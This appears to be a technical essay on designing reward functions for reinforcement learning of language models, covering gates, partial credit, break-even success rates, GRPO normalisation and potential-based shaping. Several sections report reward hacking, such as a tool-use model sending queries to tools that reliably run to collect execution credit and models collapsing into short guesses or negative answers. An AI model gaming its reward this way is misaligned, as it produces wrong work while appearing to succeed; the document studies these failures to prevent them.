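Additive credit sums the results of separate checks, so an output can fail one check and still earn credit for another. A gate withholds credit for a later level until the output reaches an earlier one. SecureCodeRL uses both. An output must parse before it can earn credit for running, but it earns the security score whether or not it parses. The security scanner, Bandit, flagged nothing in the pilot, even though 85% of one variant's outputs didn't parse. Those outputs therefore still earned 0.4 of a possible 1. This does little harm while every output gets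 the same 0.4, but a broken program would score higher on security than a working program with a risky pattern. Withholding the security score until a program passes at least one test would prevent this.

TIER combines a sum with two gates. If the verifier can't parse the sequence of tool calls, the whole reward is zero. If any call names a tool that doesn't exist, the sequence loses all its credit for matching the tools' definitions, because the verifier has no definition to check that call against. A gate is appropriate wherever a later check would be meaningless unless an earlier one passed.

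Running a program can gate later rewards on earlier steps without any extra rule. The engineering agents earn 0.1 for each milestone that appears in the program's printed output. The reward is additive, but a program that crashes while loading its data never reaches the lines that would report a trained model.

A drawback of gates is that all the outputs they stop get the same score. The web-application reward has four stages: output format, source code, ability to run and functional requirements. A page that fails either of the first two stages scores 0. If all eight pages in a group contain a source-code error, the group provides no training signal, however good the rest of the code is. Jin and colleagues started from a model that had already learned from 55,000 worked examples, which probably made such groups uncommon. A separate level for correct format would be worth considering for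 a weaker model.

### Graded and all-or-nothing levels

A designer must also decide whether an output can partly satisfy a level. TIER gives partial credit on some checks and all-or-nothing credit on others. For example, to answer "What is the weather at the destination of my next flight?", the model has to look up the flight, extract the destination and pass it to a weather tool. If the flight lookup fails, the weather call has no destination to use. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore give credit for execution only if every call succeeds, because partial credit would reward calls that produced nothing usable.

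Mistakes in a call's arguments are different, because fixing one brings the call closer to working. A schema, the formal definition of a tool, lists its parameters and their data types. TIER gives 1 point if all the tool names are valid, up to 1 for the parameters and up to 1 for the data types. Each parameter or type score is

$$\max(0,\; 1 - 0.25p)$$

where p is the number of mismatches across the whole sequence. Four mismatches remove the point entirely. A larger deduction would leave nearly correct calls with too little credit, and a smaller one would make single mistakes hardly matter.

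If the weather sequence has one argument of the wrong type and fails to run, it earns 1 for format and 2.75 for the schema, or 0.375 after scaling. A sequence that runs but returns the wrong weather earns 0.5. Read literally, these rules would also give 0.5 to an empty list of calls, because it contains no invalid name, mismatch or failed call.

The web-application reward subtracts a penalty for each unmet requirement. A missing core feature costs 0.35, while a minor visual flaw costs 0.02. If the penalties sum to P, the page earns

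$$0.2 + 0.8(1 - P)$$

with P capped just below 1. One missing core feature gives a reward of 0.72. Three bring the penalty to its cap, after which further faults make no difference. The penalties don't depend on the length of the list of requirements, so splitting one requirement into two overlapping ones can double the cost of a single fault.

Jin and colleagues compared this ladder with a binary reward given only when a page met every requirement. They measured pass rates on MiniAppBench, a benchmark of interactive web pages, and averaged them over eight evaluation runs.

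| Training | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 26.85% |
| Binary reward | 27.00% |
| Four-stage reward | 33.00% |
| Four-stage reward with token weights | 41.25% |

Training with the four-stage reward raised the score by about six points, while the binary reward barely raised it. However, Jin and colleagues chose the 3,626 training tasks partly because the model's attempts at them reached different levels, which favours a graded reward. The eight evaluation runs also don't show how much the result would vary across repeated training runs.

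The largest gain came from using the checks to locate faults. When a page scored below its group's average, training gave three times the usual weight to tokens in the code that the verifier flagged as the source of a fault. When a page scored above average, training gave slightly more weight to tokens outside the flagged code. An alternative that always penalised the flagged code, even in above-average pages, reached 37.00%. The information used to identify a level can therefore be more useful than the level's score alone.

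### Counting and weighting tests

The most common graded level for programs is the fraction of tests passed. It needs no extra checks, but it treats all tests as equally informative. If eight of ten tests use small, ordinary inputs and two use difficult ones, a program that handles only the ordinary inputs earns 0.8.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VeRPO*, weight each test by how often the current policy passes it. If ρⱼ is the share of attempts in the group that pass test j, the difficulty weight is

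$$w_j = e^{-2\rho_j}$$

A test that every attempt fails has a weight of 1, and a test that every attempt passes has a weight of 0.14. Many easy tests can still outweigh a few hard ones, so a second step divides each weight by the number of tests with similar pass rates:

$$w'_j = \frac{w_j}{\sum_{k} \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\rho_j-\rho_k)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)}$$

The sum runs over all the tests, including j, and σ is half the standard deviation of their pass rates. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.) A program's partial score is the sum of the final weights of the tests it passes.

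Suppose attempts pass each of the eight ordinary tests 90% of the time and each of the two difficult ones 10% of the time. The table shows each set's share of the maximum score.

| Weighting | Eight ordinary tests | Two difficult tests |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 80% | 20% |
| By difficulty | 45% | 55% |
| By difficulty and similarity | 17% | 83% |

VeRPO calculates one advantage from this score and another from the binary outcome, then adds them without dividing either by the standard deviation. The binary part gives a separate reward for passing the full set of tests.

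Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 7,400 programming problems, sampling ten responses to each. With one attempt per problem, VeRPO beat GRPO with a binary reward by an average of 1.26 points across six benchmarks. With up to four attempts, and the results of running each one given to the model, the average lead was 3.13 points. The largest gain was on Codeforces problems, where the success rate rose from 31.61% to 40.44%.

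Their ablations, which remove or replace one part of the method at a time, show where the gain comes from. The next table gives average results across five benchmarks in the four-attempt setting, where ordinary GRPO with a binary reward scores 51.5%.

| Partial score | Used alone | Added to the binary outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 52.5% |
| Fraction of tests passed | 51.5% | 53.1% |
| Weighted by difficulty | 51.7% | 52.0% |
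| Weighted by difficulty and similarity | 53.7% | 55.0% |

In Wang and colleagues' results, the plain fraction and the binary reward have equal averages, and the fraction does worse on only two of the five benchmarks, although the paper says it does worse than the binary reward. The equal averages agree with Li and colleagues' earlier finding that the two rewards lead to similar success rates on single attempts. Difficulty weighting barely helps until the second step corrects for the number of similar tests. About one point of VeRPO's 3.5-point lead in this table remains without any partial score, so it must come from VeRPO's other changes to GRPO. The ablations have no error bars, so differences of a point are hard to interpret.

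VeRPO also reduced the share of groups with equal rewards from 60–70% to under 25%, although the benchmark gains are better evidence that it helped.

Weighting tests by difficulty depends on the tests being correct. If a test has the wrong expected output, correct programs fail it, so it looks difficult and receives a high weight. The designer should check the tests with the lowest pass rates against a known correct solution before using the weights.

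If a problem has too few tests, wrong programs can reach even the top reward level and earn full credit. *Themis* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 4,000 problems in a widely used training collection had five tests or fewer. Its method uses a language model to write two programs for each problem, one that generates inputs and one that checks that they obey the problem's stated limits. A known correct solution then supplies the expected outputs. Some of the inputs are large, to catch programs that give the right answer too slowly. With the best model, 95% of the problems got at least 16 tests each, and the tests caught 93% of a set of deliberately varied wrong solutions. Training on these tests raised scores on three programming benchmarks by 3–5%.

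### References, execution and judges

A verifier can run an output, compare it with a stored solution or have another model judge it. Comparison takes little compute, but it can penalise correct outputs that differ from the stored solution. For example, a model asked to find Japanese restaurants in San Diego with ratings above 4.2 can filter by cuisine and then by rating, or the other way round. Both orders return the same list, but a verifier that compares the model's calls with a reference may give one of them less credit.

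Kulkarni and colleagues compared TIER with ToolRL, an earlier reward that scores tool calls by how closely they match a reference sequence. They trained the same model with each reward and tested both versions on BFCL v3, an outside benchmark of tool use. On questions where the model should not call a tool, the ToolRL version scored 0.8%, compared with 87.7% for the TIER version and 79.1% for the model before training. The ToolRL version's overall score fell from 64.3% to 37.3%. Kulkarni and colleagues developed TIER themselves, but their results suggest that reference matching can damage abilities the model already has.

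Checks based on execution accept any route to the right result, if the verifier can observe intermediate progress. The engineering agents' programs don't normally print their progress, so Yang and colleagues have a language model add print statements to each program before it runs. The seven possible messages include "loaded data", "defined model" and "trained model". The verifier searches the output for these messages and adds 0.1 for each match.

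The model that inserts these lines is a separate, frozen copy of the original Qwen2.5-3B. It is instructed to place each print statement after the step it reports and to change nothing else. If the policy inserted the statements itself, training would reward it for printing "trained model" without training anything. Freezing the copy also prevents it from learning to help the policy score. The policy's own code can still print the same words, but adding a random string to each inserted message would let the verifier ignore these imitations.

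On the three tasks for which Yang and colleagues show a comparison, average scores rose faster with the inserted messages. Without the messages, training runs more often failed to produce any valid submission. Yang and colleagues chose their 12 tasks because the untrained model could already produce at least one valid submission in 128 attempts, so the results don't show whether partial credit would help on a task with no valid submissions at the start.

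The web-application reward relies on a judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which reads each page's source code and reports errors, obstacles to running it and unmet requirements. The judge doesn't open the page in a browser, so a failure at the "ability to run" stage is a prediction. This avoids simulating clicks on every page, but the judge can miss faults that appear only in use. Jin and colleagues measured their final results with the benchmarks' own procedures, so the reported gains don't depend on this judge.

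### Checking a graph as the model builds it

A verifier can check some outputs step by step. A neutral carbon atom forms at most four bonds, so if a model builds molecules atom by atom, the verifier can reject a fifth bond as soon as the model proposes it. The designer could also give a small reward for every legal step, but the model would then get more reward for building larger molecules, much as the boat got more by circling.

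ComfySearch checks every step but gives no reward for passing the check. It trains a 7-billion-parameter model to build workflows for ComfyUI, a program in which users connect processing steps, called nodes, into a graph that generates images or video. Each time the model adds a node or a connection, a validator checks that the change is valid and fits the existing graph. If not, the graph stays as it was and the model receives an explanation. Since the graph is always valid, an extra reward level for validity wouldn't distinguish one graph from another.

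The reward comes only at the end. If the output has the wrong format, or if the final graph contains a node type that the model's record of its steps doesn't mention, the reward is −1. Otherwise, the reward is

$$\frac{2 + r}{3}$$

where r is the share of node types in a reference graph that also appear in the model's graph. A valid graph that works with entirely different nodes earns 0.67. The formula ignores how the nodes connect, and unnecessary nodes cost nothing.

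Su and colleagues tested the trained model on 200 tasks. Its graphs ran without errors on 92.5% of them and met all the requirements on 71.5%. On the most creative tasks, 95% of the graphs ran but only 42.5% met the requirements. The validator can ensure that a graph runs, but not that it does what the user asked. The model had supervised training before reinforcement learning, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the reward.

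### TIER's results

TIER tests individual levels in the most detail. Kulkarni and colleagues built 163 working tools and wrote queries that need up to six chained calls, along with some that no tool can answer. They trained Qwen3-8B on 944 queries using GRPO, with eight rollouts per query, and tested it on 766 queries that used different tools. The trained versions differed only in their reward. The binary-style reward checks only the format and the final answer.

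| Reward | Overall | 1 call | 2 calls | 3 calls | 4 calls | 5 calls | 6 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary-style | 66.15% | 94.38% | 1.25% | 3.33% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Binary-style + execution | 63.58% | 87.29% | 12.63% | 6.67% | 2.22% | 0% | 0% |
| Binary-style + schema | 71.28% | 95.21% | 14.74% | 20.00% | 22.22% | 0% | 0% |
| All of TIER | 98.57% | 99.38% | 97.89% | 100% | 93.33% | 90% | 90% |
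| ToolRL | 67.49% | 90.00% | 14.74% | 17.33% | 24.44% | 0% | 0% |

The overall scores understate the difference on longer chains. Judging from the percentages, about 70% of the test queries probably need one call or none, so a model can score 66% while failing nearly everything else. There are probably only about ten queries each at five and six calls. With so few, nine correct answers out of ten are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate from about 55% to nearly 100%. The gap between 1.25% and 97.89% at two calls is much stronger evidence.

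Before training, the model solved none of the queries that needed two or more calls, so a binary reward had almost nothing to reinforce. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the model's score on two-call queries to 72% and its overall score to 79.56%, which was higher than the overall scores with the binary-style reward and ToolRL. A binary reward might therefore have done much better if the model had first learned from examples, but Kulkarni and colleagues didn't test this.

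Adding credit for execution without the schema checks reduced overall accuracy. When Kulkarni and colleagues read the rollouts, they found that the model was sending most queries to a few tools that reliably ran, which earned the execution credit even though the answers were wrong. Accuracy on queries that needed just one call fell to 87.29%, from 94.38% with the simpler reward.

Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that the schema checks prevent this exploit. The checks don't rule it out directly, since a well-formed call to an irrelevant tool passes all of them. They may work by giving credit to a nearly correct call to the right tool, which would otherwise earn no more than any other failed call. The schema checks alone weren't enough, as accuracy at five and six calls stayed at zero until the reward included both components. Removing one component at a time can reveal such interactions, which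 comparing the full ladder with a binary reward would miss.

The advantage was much smaller on BFCL v3, where TIER scored 68.92% overall, the binary-style reward 66.30% and the untrained model 64.31%. All the experiments used one model size, and the training tools always returned the same result for the same call. Real tools can be slow, fail unpredictably or have effects that can't be undone, which makes it harder to run every attempt just to score it.

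## Setting the size of each reward

The sizes of the rewards matter as well as their order, because they determine which risks are worth taking. A designer might rank a wrong output above a crash and a correct output above both. If the wrong output earns nearly as much as the correct one, a model that could sometimes solve the task will earn more on average by printing something wrong every time than by attempting a solution that might crash.

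### The break-even chance of success

Suppose a model can respond to a task in two ways. The safe way always produces a wrong output that earns a reward of s. The ambitious way produces a correct output with probability q, which earns F, and otherwise fails and earns f. The ambitious way therefore averages qF + (1 − q)f. Setting this equal to s and solving for q gives the break-even chance of success:

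$$q = \frac{s - f}{F - f}$$

On the doubling ladder, the program that prints n + 2 always earns 0.5. If an ambitious attempt earns 1 when it works and 0.1 when it crashes, the break-even chance of success is 0.4/0.9, or about 44%. Below that chance, the safe wrong output earns more on average.

The table applies the formula to some of the earlier ladders. For web applications, the safe output is a page that lacks one core feature, and the failure is a page that the judge predicts will not run.

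| Reward | Failed attempt | Safe wrong output | Correct output | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| CodeRL | −0.6 | −0.3 | 1 | 19% |
| Doubling ladder | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 44% |
| SecureCodeRL (correctness part) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 50% |
| Web applications | 0.1 | 0.72 | 1 | 69% |

A binary reward makes the ambitious attempt worthwhile at any chance of success, but it gives the policy no incentive to avoid crashes. With CodeRL's rewards, the safe output has the higher average reward only when the chance of success is below about one in five. With SecureCodeRL's, it does whenever the chance is below one in two. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem, an ambitious attempt averages 0.44 under SecureCodeRL, less than the 0.6 for a wrong output, which can be any printed text. Under CodeRL, the attempt averages −0.12, more than the −0.3 for a wrong output.

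Adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the break-even chance unchanged. SecureCodeRL's security score therefore does not affect it if every program gets full marks for security. But suppose the ambitious solution needs a function that the scanner flags, and so loses half of the 0.4 available for security. The safe program then gets 0.76 in total, while the ambitious one gets 0.80 if it works and 0.32 if it crashes, so the break-even chance rises to 92%.

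The table also assumes that failed attempts crash, but many print a wrong answer instead and earn as much as the safe output. So f should be the average reward of serious attempts that fail. If they failed in the proportions that Sijwali and Saha counted (60% wrong output, 25% no output and 15% errors), f would be 0.49 on SecureCodeRL's ladder and the break-even chance would be 22%. On CodeRL's ladder, the break-even chance would be 3%.

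Large penalties for failure raise the break-even chance of success. Under the reward for machine-learning engineering agents, a program that crashes after two milestones earns −9.8. If a simple program reliably scores 0.5 and a better one would score 0.9, the better one is worth attempting only if it works at least 96% of the time.

A designer can also start from a success rate and use the formula to set the rewards. If the model solves a task 10% of the time, and failure earns 0 and success earns 1, the safe output should earn less than 0.1 to encourage attempts. On SecureCodeRL's ladder, raising full credit from 1 to 4.2 would lower the break-even chance from 50% to 10% without changing the lower levels. But models that need partial credit often succeed much less than 10% of the time, so even small rewards for wrong outputs can favour the safe output early in training. Switching to a binary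 reward after a warm-up, as Sun and colleagues did, lowers the break-even chance to zero.

### How group normalisation enlarges a small bonus

The break-even formula compares average rewards, but GRPO trains on group-normalised advantages, so a small reward can have a much larger effect than its size suggests. Suppose a designer adds a reward of 0.05 for an easily checked property of the output, and four of eight rollouts have that property. The table shows the advantages when all eight rollouts are wrong and when one of the four with the property is correct. The last column shows the advantages under Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

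| Group | Rollouts | Reward | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 4 wrong, with bonus | 0.05 | +1.00 | +0.025 |
| All wrong | 4 wrong, no bonus | 0 | −1.00 | −0.025 |
| One correct | 1 correct, with bonus | 1.05 | +2.64 | +0.90 |
| One correct | 3 wrong, with bonus | 0.05 | −0.29 | −0.10 |
| One correct | 4 wrong, no bonus | 0 | −0.44 | −0.15 |

Under GRPO, the bonus separates the advantages of the wrong outputs by only 0.15 in the group with a correct output, but by 2 in the group without one. Cutting the bonus from 0.05 to 0.001 would leave the gap of 2 almost unchanged, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. If only one of eight wrong outputs earned the bonus, its advantage would be +2.65, the same as for a lone correct output under a binary reward.

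The bonus therefore has most influence when the model is weakest, because few groups then contain a correct output.

Dr. GRPO calculates each advantage as

$$\hat{A}_i = r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)$$

The bonus now separates the wrong outputs by 0.05 in both groups, as the designer intended. (Dr. GRPO also divides by a fixed maximum length, where GRPO divides by each output's length.) But useful partial credit shrinks too. In the all-wrong group, the advantages are 40 times smaller than under GRPO, so a level worth 0.05 will do little to get learning started. The designer can make the early levels worth more, but that raises the break-even chance.

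In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li and colleagues used the exact expected update for groups of eight to calculate which action a simplified policy settles on under each method. The policy has three actions. One earns nothing, one always earns the bonus, and one attempts the task and earns the main reward with a fixed probability. The table shows the largest bonus for each method, as a fraction of the main reward, at which the policy settled on attempting the task.

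| Chance of success | Dr. GRPO | GRPO, starting with 85% attempts | GRPO, starting with 10% attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 70% | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

Dr. GRPO matches the break-even formula exactly. GRPO tolerates larger bonuses than the formula allows on easy tasks, but only smaller ones on hard tasks, where many groups contain no success. At success rates of 20% or below, GRPO settles on the bonus from both starting points, even when the bonus is a thousandth of the main reward. These calculations are for a policy with three actions, but they imply that no fixed bonus is small enough for a training set that includes very hard tasks.

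### What happens when rewards are added

The simplest way to combine several rewards is a weighted sum. In their mathematics tests, Li and colleagues added a second reward to the one for correctness, given either for responses of under 200 tokens or for negative final answers. Rewarding brevity is reasonable, since short correct solutions exist, but the reward for negative answers imitates a faulty grader, because only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer.

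Each model trained for 500 steps without a KL penalty. The table shows the share of about 1,500 held-out problems that Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B each solved in at least one of four attempts. All rows use GRPO unless marked otherwise.

| Training reward | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.0% | 14.0% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Correctness only | 48.1% | 48.1% | 63.4% | 63.4% |
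| Equal weights | 13.8% | 2.6% | 22.0% | 4.1% |
| Equal weights, Dr. GRPO | 17.4% | 3.6% | 21.2% | 3.9% |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 second reward | 20.2% | 4.0% | 21.3% | 61.6% |
| Paid only if both are satisfied | 14.2% | 38.7% | 21.9% | 5.1% |
| Second reward gated on correctness | 45.3% | 49.4% | 58.1% | 63.2% |

With equal weights, the models learned to give short guesses or negative answers almost every time. The break-even formula predicts this, since a wrong output with the second reward earns as much as a correct output without it. Dr. GRPO doesn't help, because the problem is in the average reward itself.

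The formula doesn't explain the results with weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity. Trained with these weights, Qwen3-4B answered 20.0% of problems correctly on single attempts and nearly always kept its response short, for an average reward of 0.28. The version trained on correctness alone was right 50.3% of the time and brief 19.9% of the time, so it would have averaged 0.47 under the same weights. Training on the weighted reward thus produced a lower weighted reward than training without the brevity term. Li and colleagues attribute the failure of small weights to hard problems, where a group often contains no correct output and normalisation gives the second reward its full influence. They didn't test Dr. GRPO with a small weight, so it is unclear whether dropping the division would have prevented this collapse.

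Varying the weight of the negative-answer reward from 0.1 to 0.5 changed only how soon Qwen3-1.7B collapsed. A weight of 0.1 was harmless for Qwen3-4B, so a trial on one model may not show whether a weight is safe on another. A trial that ends too early can also miss a collapse. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, trained with equal weights, kept up with correctness-only training for most of its run before its single-attempt accuracy fell to 4.4%, compared with 70.8% for correctness alone.

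Two common remedies also failed. Normalising each reward separately before adding the rewards together left both Qwen models solving between 2% and 22% of problems in four attempts. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 didn't prevent the collapse, while a coefficient of 1 kept the models at about their original accuracy.

The pattern was similar for programs. When Li and colleagues gave equal weight to passing all the tests and running in under 60 milliseconds, Qwen3-1.7B solved 9.6% of problems in four attempts, compared with 32.5% when they rewarded only correctness.

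### Gates and bonuses for correct outputs only

The last row of the mathematics table uses a gate. If C is 1 for a correct output and 0 otherwise, and B is 1 when the output satisfies the second reward, the combined reward is

$$C\,\frac{1 + \lambda B}{1 + \lambda}$$

With λ = 1, a wrong output earns 0 whatever its length, a correct long output earns 0.5, and a correct brief one earns 1. The break-even chance is zero, and the second reward has no effect in a group with no correct output. Li and colleagues prove that, in their simplified model, this gate leads the policy to attempt the task from any starting point if it has any chance of success.

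The gate also kept much of the second reward's benefit. Compared with correctness-only training, it shortened responses by 33% for Qwen3-1.7B and 44% for Qwen3-4B, but lowered the share of problems solved by three to five percentage points. In the programming test with the 60-millisecond limit, Qwen3-1.7B solved 35.5% of problems, and its average running time fell from 359 to 307 milliseconds.

Rewarding an output only when it satisfies both conditions works much less well, because a correct but long output earns nothing. The model therefore gets no reward for learning to solve the problem before it learns to do so briefly. When the second condition was a negative answer, only about 5% of problems could earn any legitimate reward.

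To choose which reward to use as the gate, Li and colleagues propose training the model briefly on each reward alone and picking the one that moves the policy least from its starting point. That reward was correctness in every test, but the method requires an extra training run for each reward, which is unnecessary when the designer already knows that correctness is the goal.

A security reward can also depend on a less strict condition than passing a test. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) adds a term that ties the security reward to a measure of preserved functionality, which compares each program with the one the model wrote before this training. Large deletions lower the measure, while moderate additions are allowed for security fixes.

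*ARISE* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus only for correct outputs, without scaling down the main reward. The system solves mathematics problems using a library of short written strategies, called skills, which the model extracts from its own successful solutions. A wrong answer earns 0, a correct answer without a skill earns 1, and a correct answer with a skill earns 2. Training starts with a binary reward while the library fills up, then adds the bonus.

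Although this bonus gives the model no reason to prefer a wrong answer, its size still matters. If the model solves a problem with probability p₁ without a skill and p₂ with one, using the skill earns more on average whenever 2p₂ > p₁. A skill that reduced the success rate from 50% to 26% would therefore still increase the average reward. For a bonus of b on top of a reward of 1, the condition is

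$$p_2 > \frac{p_1}{1 + b}$$

A bonus of 0.1 would encourage using the skill only if doing so kept at least 91% of the original success rate. The same condition applies to the brevity gate, with λ in place of b. But a larger λ doesn't always reduce accuracy. In the Qwen3-1.7B brevity test, accuracy stayed between 25% and 28% as λ ranged from 0.25 to 4, with no clear trend.

Group normalisation can also turn a bonus for some correct answers into a penalty for others. If all eight answers in a group are correct and the four that use a particular skill earn a bonus, those four get an advantage of +1 and the other four get −1. Training then discourages correct answers that don't use the skill.

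Qwen3-4B trained with ARISE scored 75.4% on problems from the 2023 AMC competition, compared with 72.9% with ordinary GRPO. On Omni-MATH, a harder collection, it scored 26.8%, compared with 23.9%. ARISE changes both the library and the reward, so these comparisons don't show how much the bonus contributed.

Gates suit extra aims such as brevity, speed and security, but not the lower levels of a partial-credit ladder. Withholding all of that credit until the output is correct makes the reward binary again.

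### CrossEnv's reward

Many practical rewards combine a weighted sum with conditional bonuses. Yu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *CrossEnv*, trained models to complete tasks across several services, such as booking a flight and hotel and then a restaurant that fits the arrival time. They published every weight in their reward:

$$R = 0.85(P_T - P_0) - 0.20(V_T - V_0) - 0.01n + 0.10I_F + 0.05I_F I_D e$$

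P is the weighted share of task checks that pass, and V is the weighted share of constraints that the agent has violated. The subscripts 0 and T mark the start and end of the attempt, and n is the number of invalid actions. I_F is 1 if every check passes and the final answer is valid, and I_D is 1 if the agent has followed the rules for discovering tools. The efficiency score e falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the agent uses more turns. For tasks with three or more services, it stays at 1 for up to 30 turns and reaches 0 at 40.

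The table uses an example task with ten equally weighted checks and five equally weighted constraints. No check passes at the start, and the agent follows the tool rules.

| Outcome | Progress | Penalties | Completion and efficiency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes one invalid call and stops | 0 | −0.01 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Passes eight checks and stops | 0.68 | 0 | 0 | 0.68 |
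| Passes eight checks, violates one constraint | 0.68 | −0.04 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Passes all ten in 35 turns | 0.85 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.975 |
| Passes all ten in 30 turns | 0.85 | 0 | 0.15 | 1.00 |

Subtracting P₀ prevents an agent from earning credit for checks that passed before it did anything. Both bonuses depend on completing the whole task, so they raise the value of the last two checks from 0.17 to as much as 0.32. An agent that has passed eight checks can stop with 0.68 or continue. If failure would break one constraint and lower the reward to 0.64, while success would raise it to 1.00, continuing increases the expected reward when the chance of success is above (0.68 − 0.64)/(1.00 − 0.64), or 11%. This threshold is low because the agent keeps most of the reward for its earlier progress even if it fails.

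The penalty for invalid actions is riskier than its size suggests. Yu and colleagues use GRPO with eight attempts per task and divide each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation plus 0.000001. That added constant is too small to dampen even a reward difference of 0.01. Suppose no attempt in a group passes a check, four agents do nothing, and four each make one invalid call. The agents that did nothing get an advantage of +1, while those that made a call get −1. Applying the penalty only to attempts that pass at least one new check would prevent this.

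Such groups are probably uncommon because the models first learned from 800 worked examples that each used a single service, and because Yu and colleagues kept only tasks that an agent had solved in at least two of five attempts. The trained version of Qwen3-8B scored higher than the original on all four outside benchmarks, rising from 1.7 to 10.8 on a test of planning for shopping tasks. Yu and colleagues didn't compare their weights with alternatives, so these gains don't show whether the weights are well chosen.

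## Rewarding progress during generation without changing the goal

CrossEnv scores each attempt once, at the end, by how much its progress has risen since the start. A designer could instead reward each change in progress as it happens, which would identify the steps that helped. But the agent may then collect step rewards without ever reaching the goal, as happened with the bicycle that went in circles. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a form of step reward that removes this danger. Under GRPO, however, this form doesn't help when every rollout in a group fails, so some recent methods relax it.

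### Potential-based shaping

The designer first assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state s. A step from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor, which reduces a reward's value by a fixed proportion for each step of delay. With no discount (γ = 1), the extra reward is the change in potential, so a step forward and a step back cancel out.

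Over an episode that passes through states s₀ to s_T, the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The sum telescopes because every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once. The policy can't affect Φ(s₀) because it doesn't choose the starting state. If the designer sets Φ(s_T) to zero, the total reward of every episode from the same start changes by the same constant. Yi and Song (2026) state the result in *HARNESSMDP* for episodes of limited length without a discount. Every policy's average reward falls by the average initial potential, so the ranking of policies, including which is best, stays the same.

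If the final potential isn't zero, the agent keeps a reward that depends on where it stopped. Suppose an agent writes the doubling program one edit at a time. Submitting the program ends the episode and earns 1 if the program is correct. The potential is 0.3 once the program reads the number, 0.6 once it also computes the double, and 0.9 once it also prints the result.

| Episode | Shaping rewards | Total, final potential zero | Total, final potential kept |
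|---|---|---|---|
| Reads, doubles, prints, submits | +0.3, +0.3, +0.3, −0.9 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Reads, doubles, submits | +0.3, +0.3, −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Reads, deletes the line, reads again, submits | +0.3, −0.3, +0.3, −0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

*The shaping rewards are for a final potential of zero. Keeping the final potential removes the last, negative one.*

If the final potential is kept, a policy that always submits the program without a print statement averages 0.6, while a policy that submits a correct program 30% of the time and an empty file otherwise averages 0.57. Setting the final potential to zero changes these averages to 0 and 0.3, so the policy that sometimes submits a correct program correctly scores higher.

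The guarantee also requires the potential to depend on the state the agent reaches, not on the kind of action it takes. Yi and Song train a controller that directs a language model through seven operations, including checking, revising and submitting. They prove that a bonus for choosing an operation can change which policy is best. For example, if an unnecessary check lowers the quality of the result by 0.02 but earns a bonus of 0.05, the best policy makes the check every time. Yi and Song therefore reward the controller only for the quality of the finished task.

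### Why strict shaping doesn't rescue a failing group

All the rollouts in a GRPO group start from the same prompt, so they have the same initial potential, Φ(s₀). Without a discount, strict shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to each rollout's total reward, and subtracting the group mean removes it. The advantages are therefore the same as without shaping, and a group in which every rollout fails still provides no training signal.

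Whether giving each step its own credit solves the problem depends on how the algorithm calculates that credit. Many methods use the return-to-go, the sum of the rewards from a step to the end of the episode. The table shows the reward and the return-to-go for each step of the failed program that reads, doubles and submits.

| Step | Potential before the step | Step's own reward | Return-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|
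| Reads the number | 0 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Computes the double | 0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Submits | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

Under strict shaping, a failed rollout's return-to-go is minus the potential before the step, whichever action the model takes. This term acts as a baseline, so on average it doesn't favour one action over another.

Crediting each step with only its own reward separates useful edits from useless ones, even in a failed rollout, but it ignores later gains. If the agent has to delete a hopeless draft with a potential of 0.6 before it can write a better one, the deletion gets the full −0.6 and no credit for the improvement that follows. The proof above covers the sum over a whole episode, so it doesn't apply when each step is credited separately.

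The remaining option is to keep the final potential and accept that this changes the objective. Two of the methods below take this option and try to limit the harm it causes.

### Repeated bonuses and one-time milestones

Many designers don't use a potential and instead add a bonus for behaviour that looks useful. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined rewards of this kind that a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote for small simulated agents. Most of the agents were in MiniGrid, a set of grid-world puzzles. In the DoorKey puzzle, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal.

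One of the generated rewards gave the agent 0.02 for every forward step. On the 8×8 version of DoorKey, the agent learned to walk in circles and solved the puzzle only about 5% of the time. Ten forward steps add up to as much reward as a single 0.2 bonus for picking up the key, and the agent can keep walking. Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding and point out that repeated bonuses can also favour longer episodes.

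A one-time milestone bonus limits how much the agent can collect. The reward function needs some memory to enforce this, since an agent could otherwise drop the key and pick it up again for another bonus. Wang and colleagues give each reward function a record that lasts for one episode and can store whether the key bonus has already been given. The agent still keeps the bonus if it then fails, so a milestone changes the objective in the same way as a final potential above zero, and the break-even formula applies to it.

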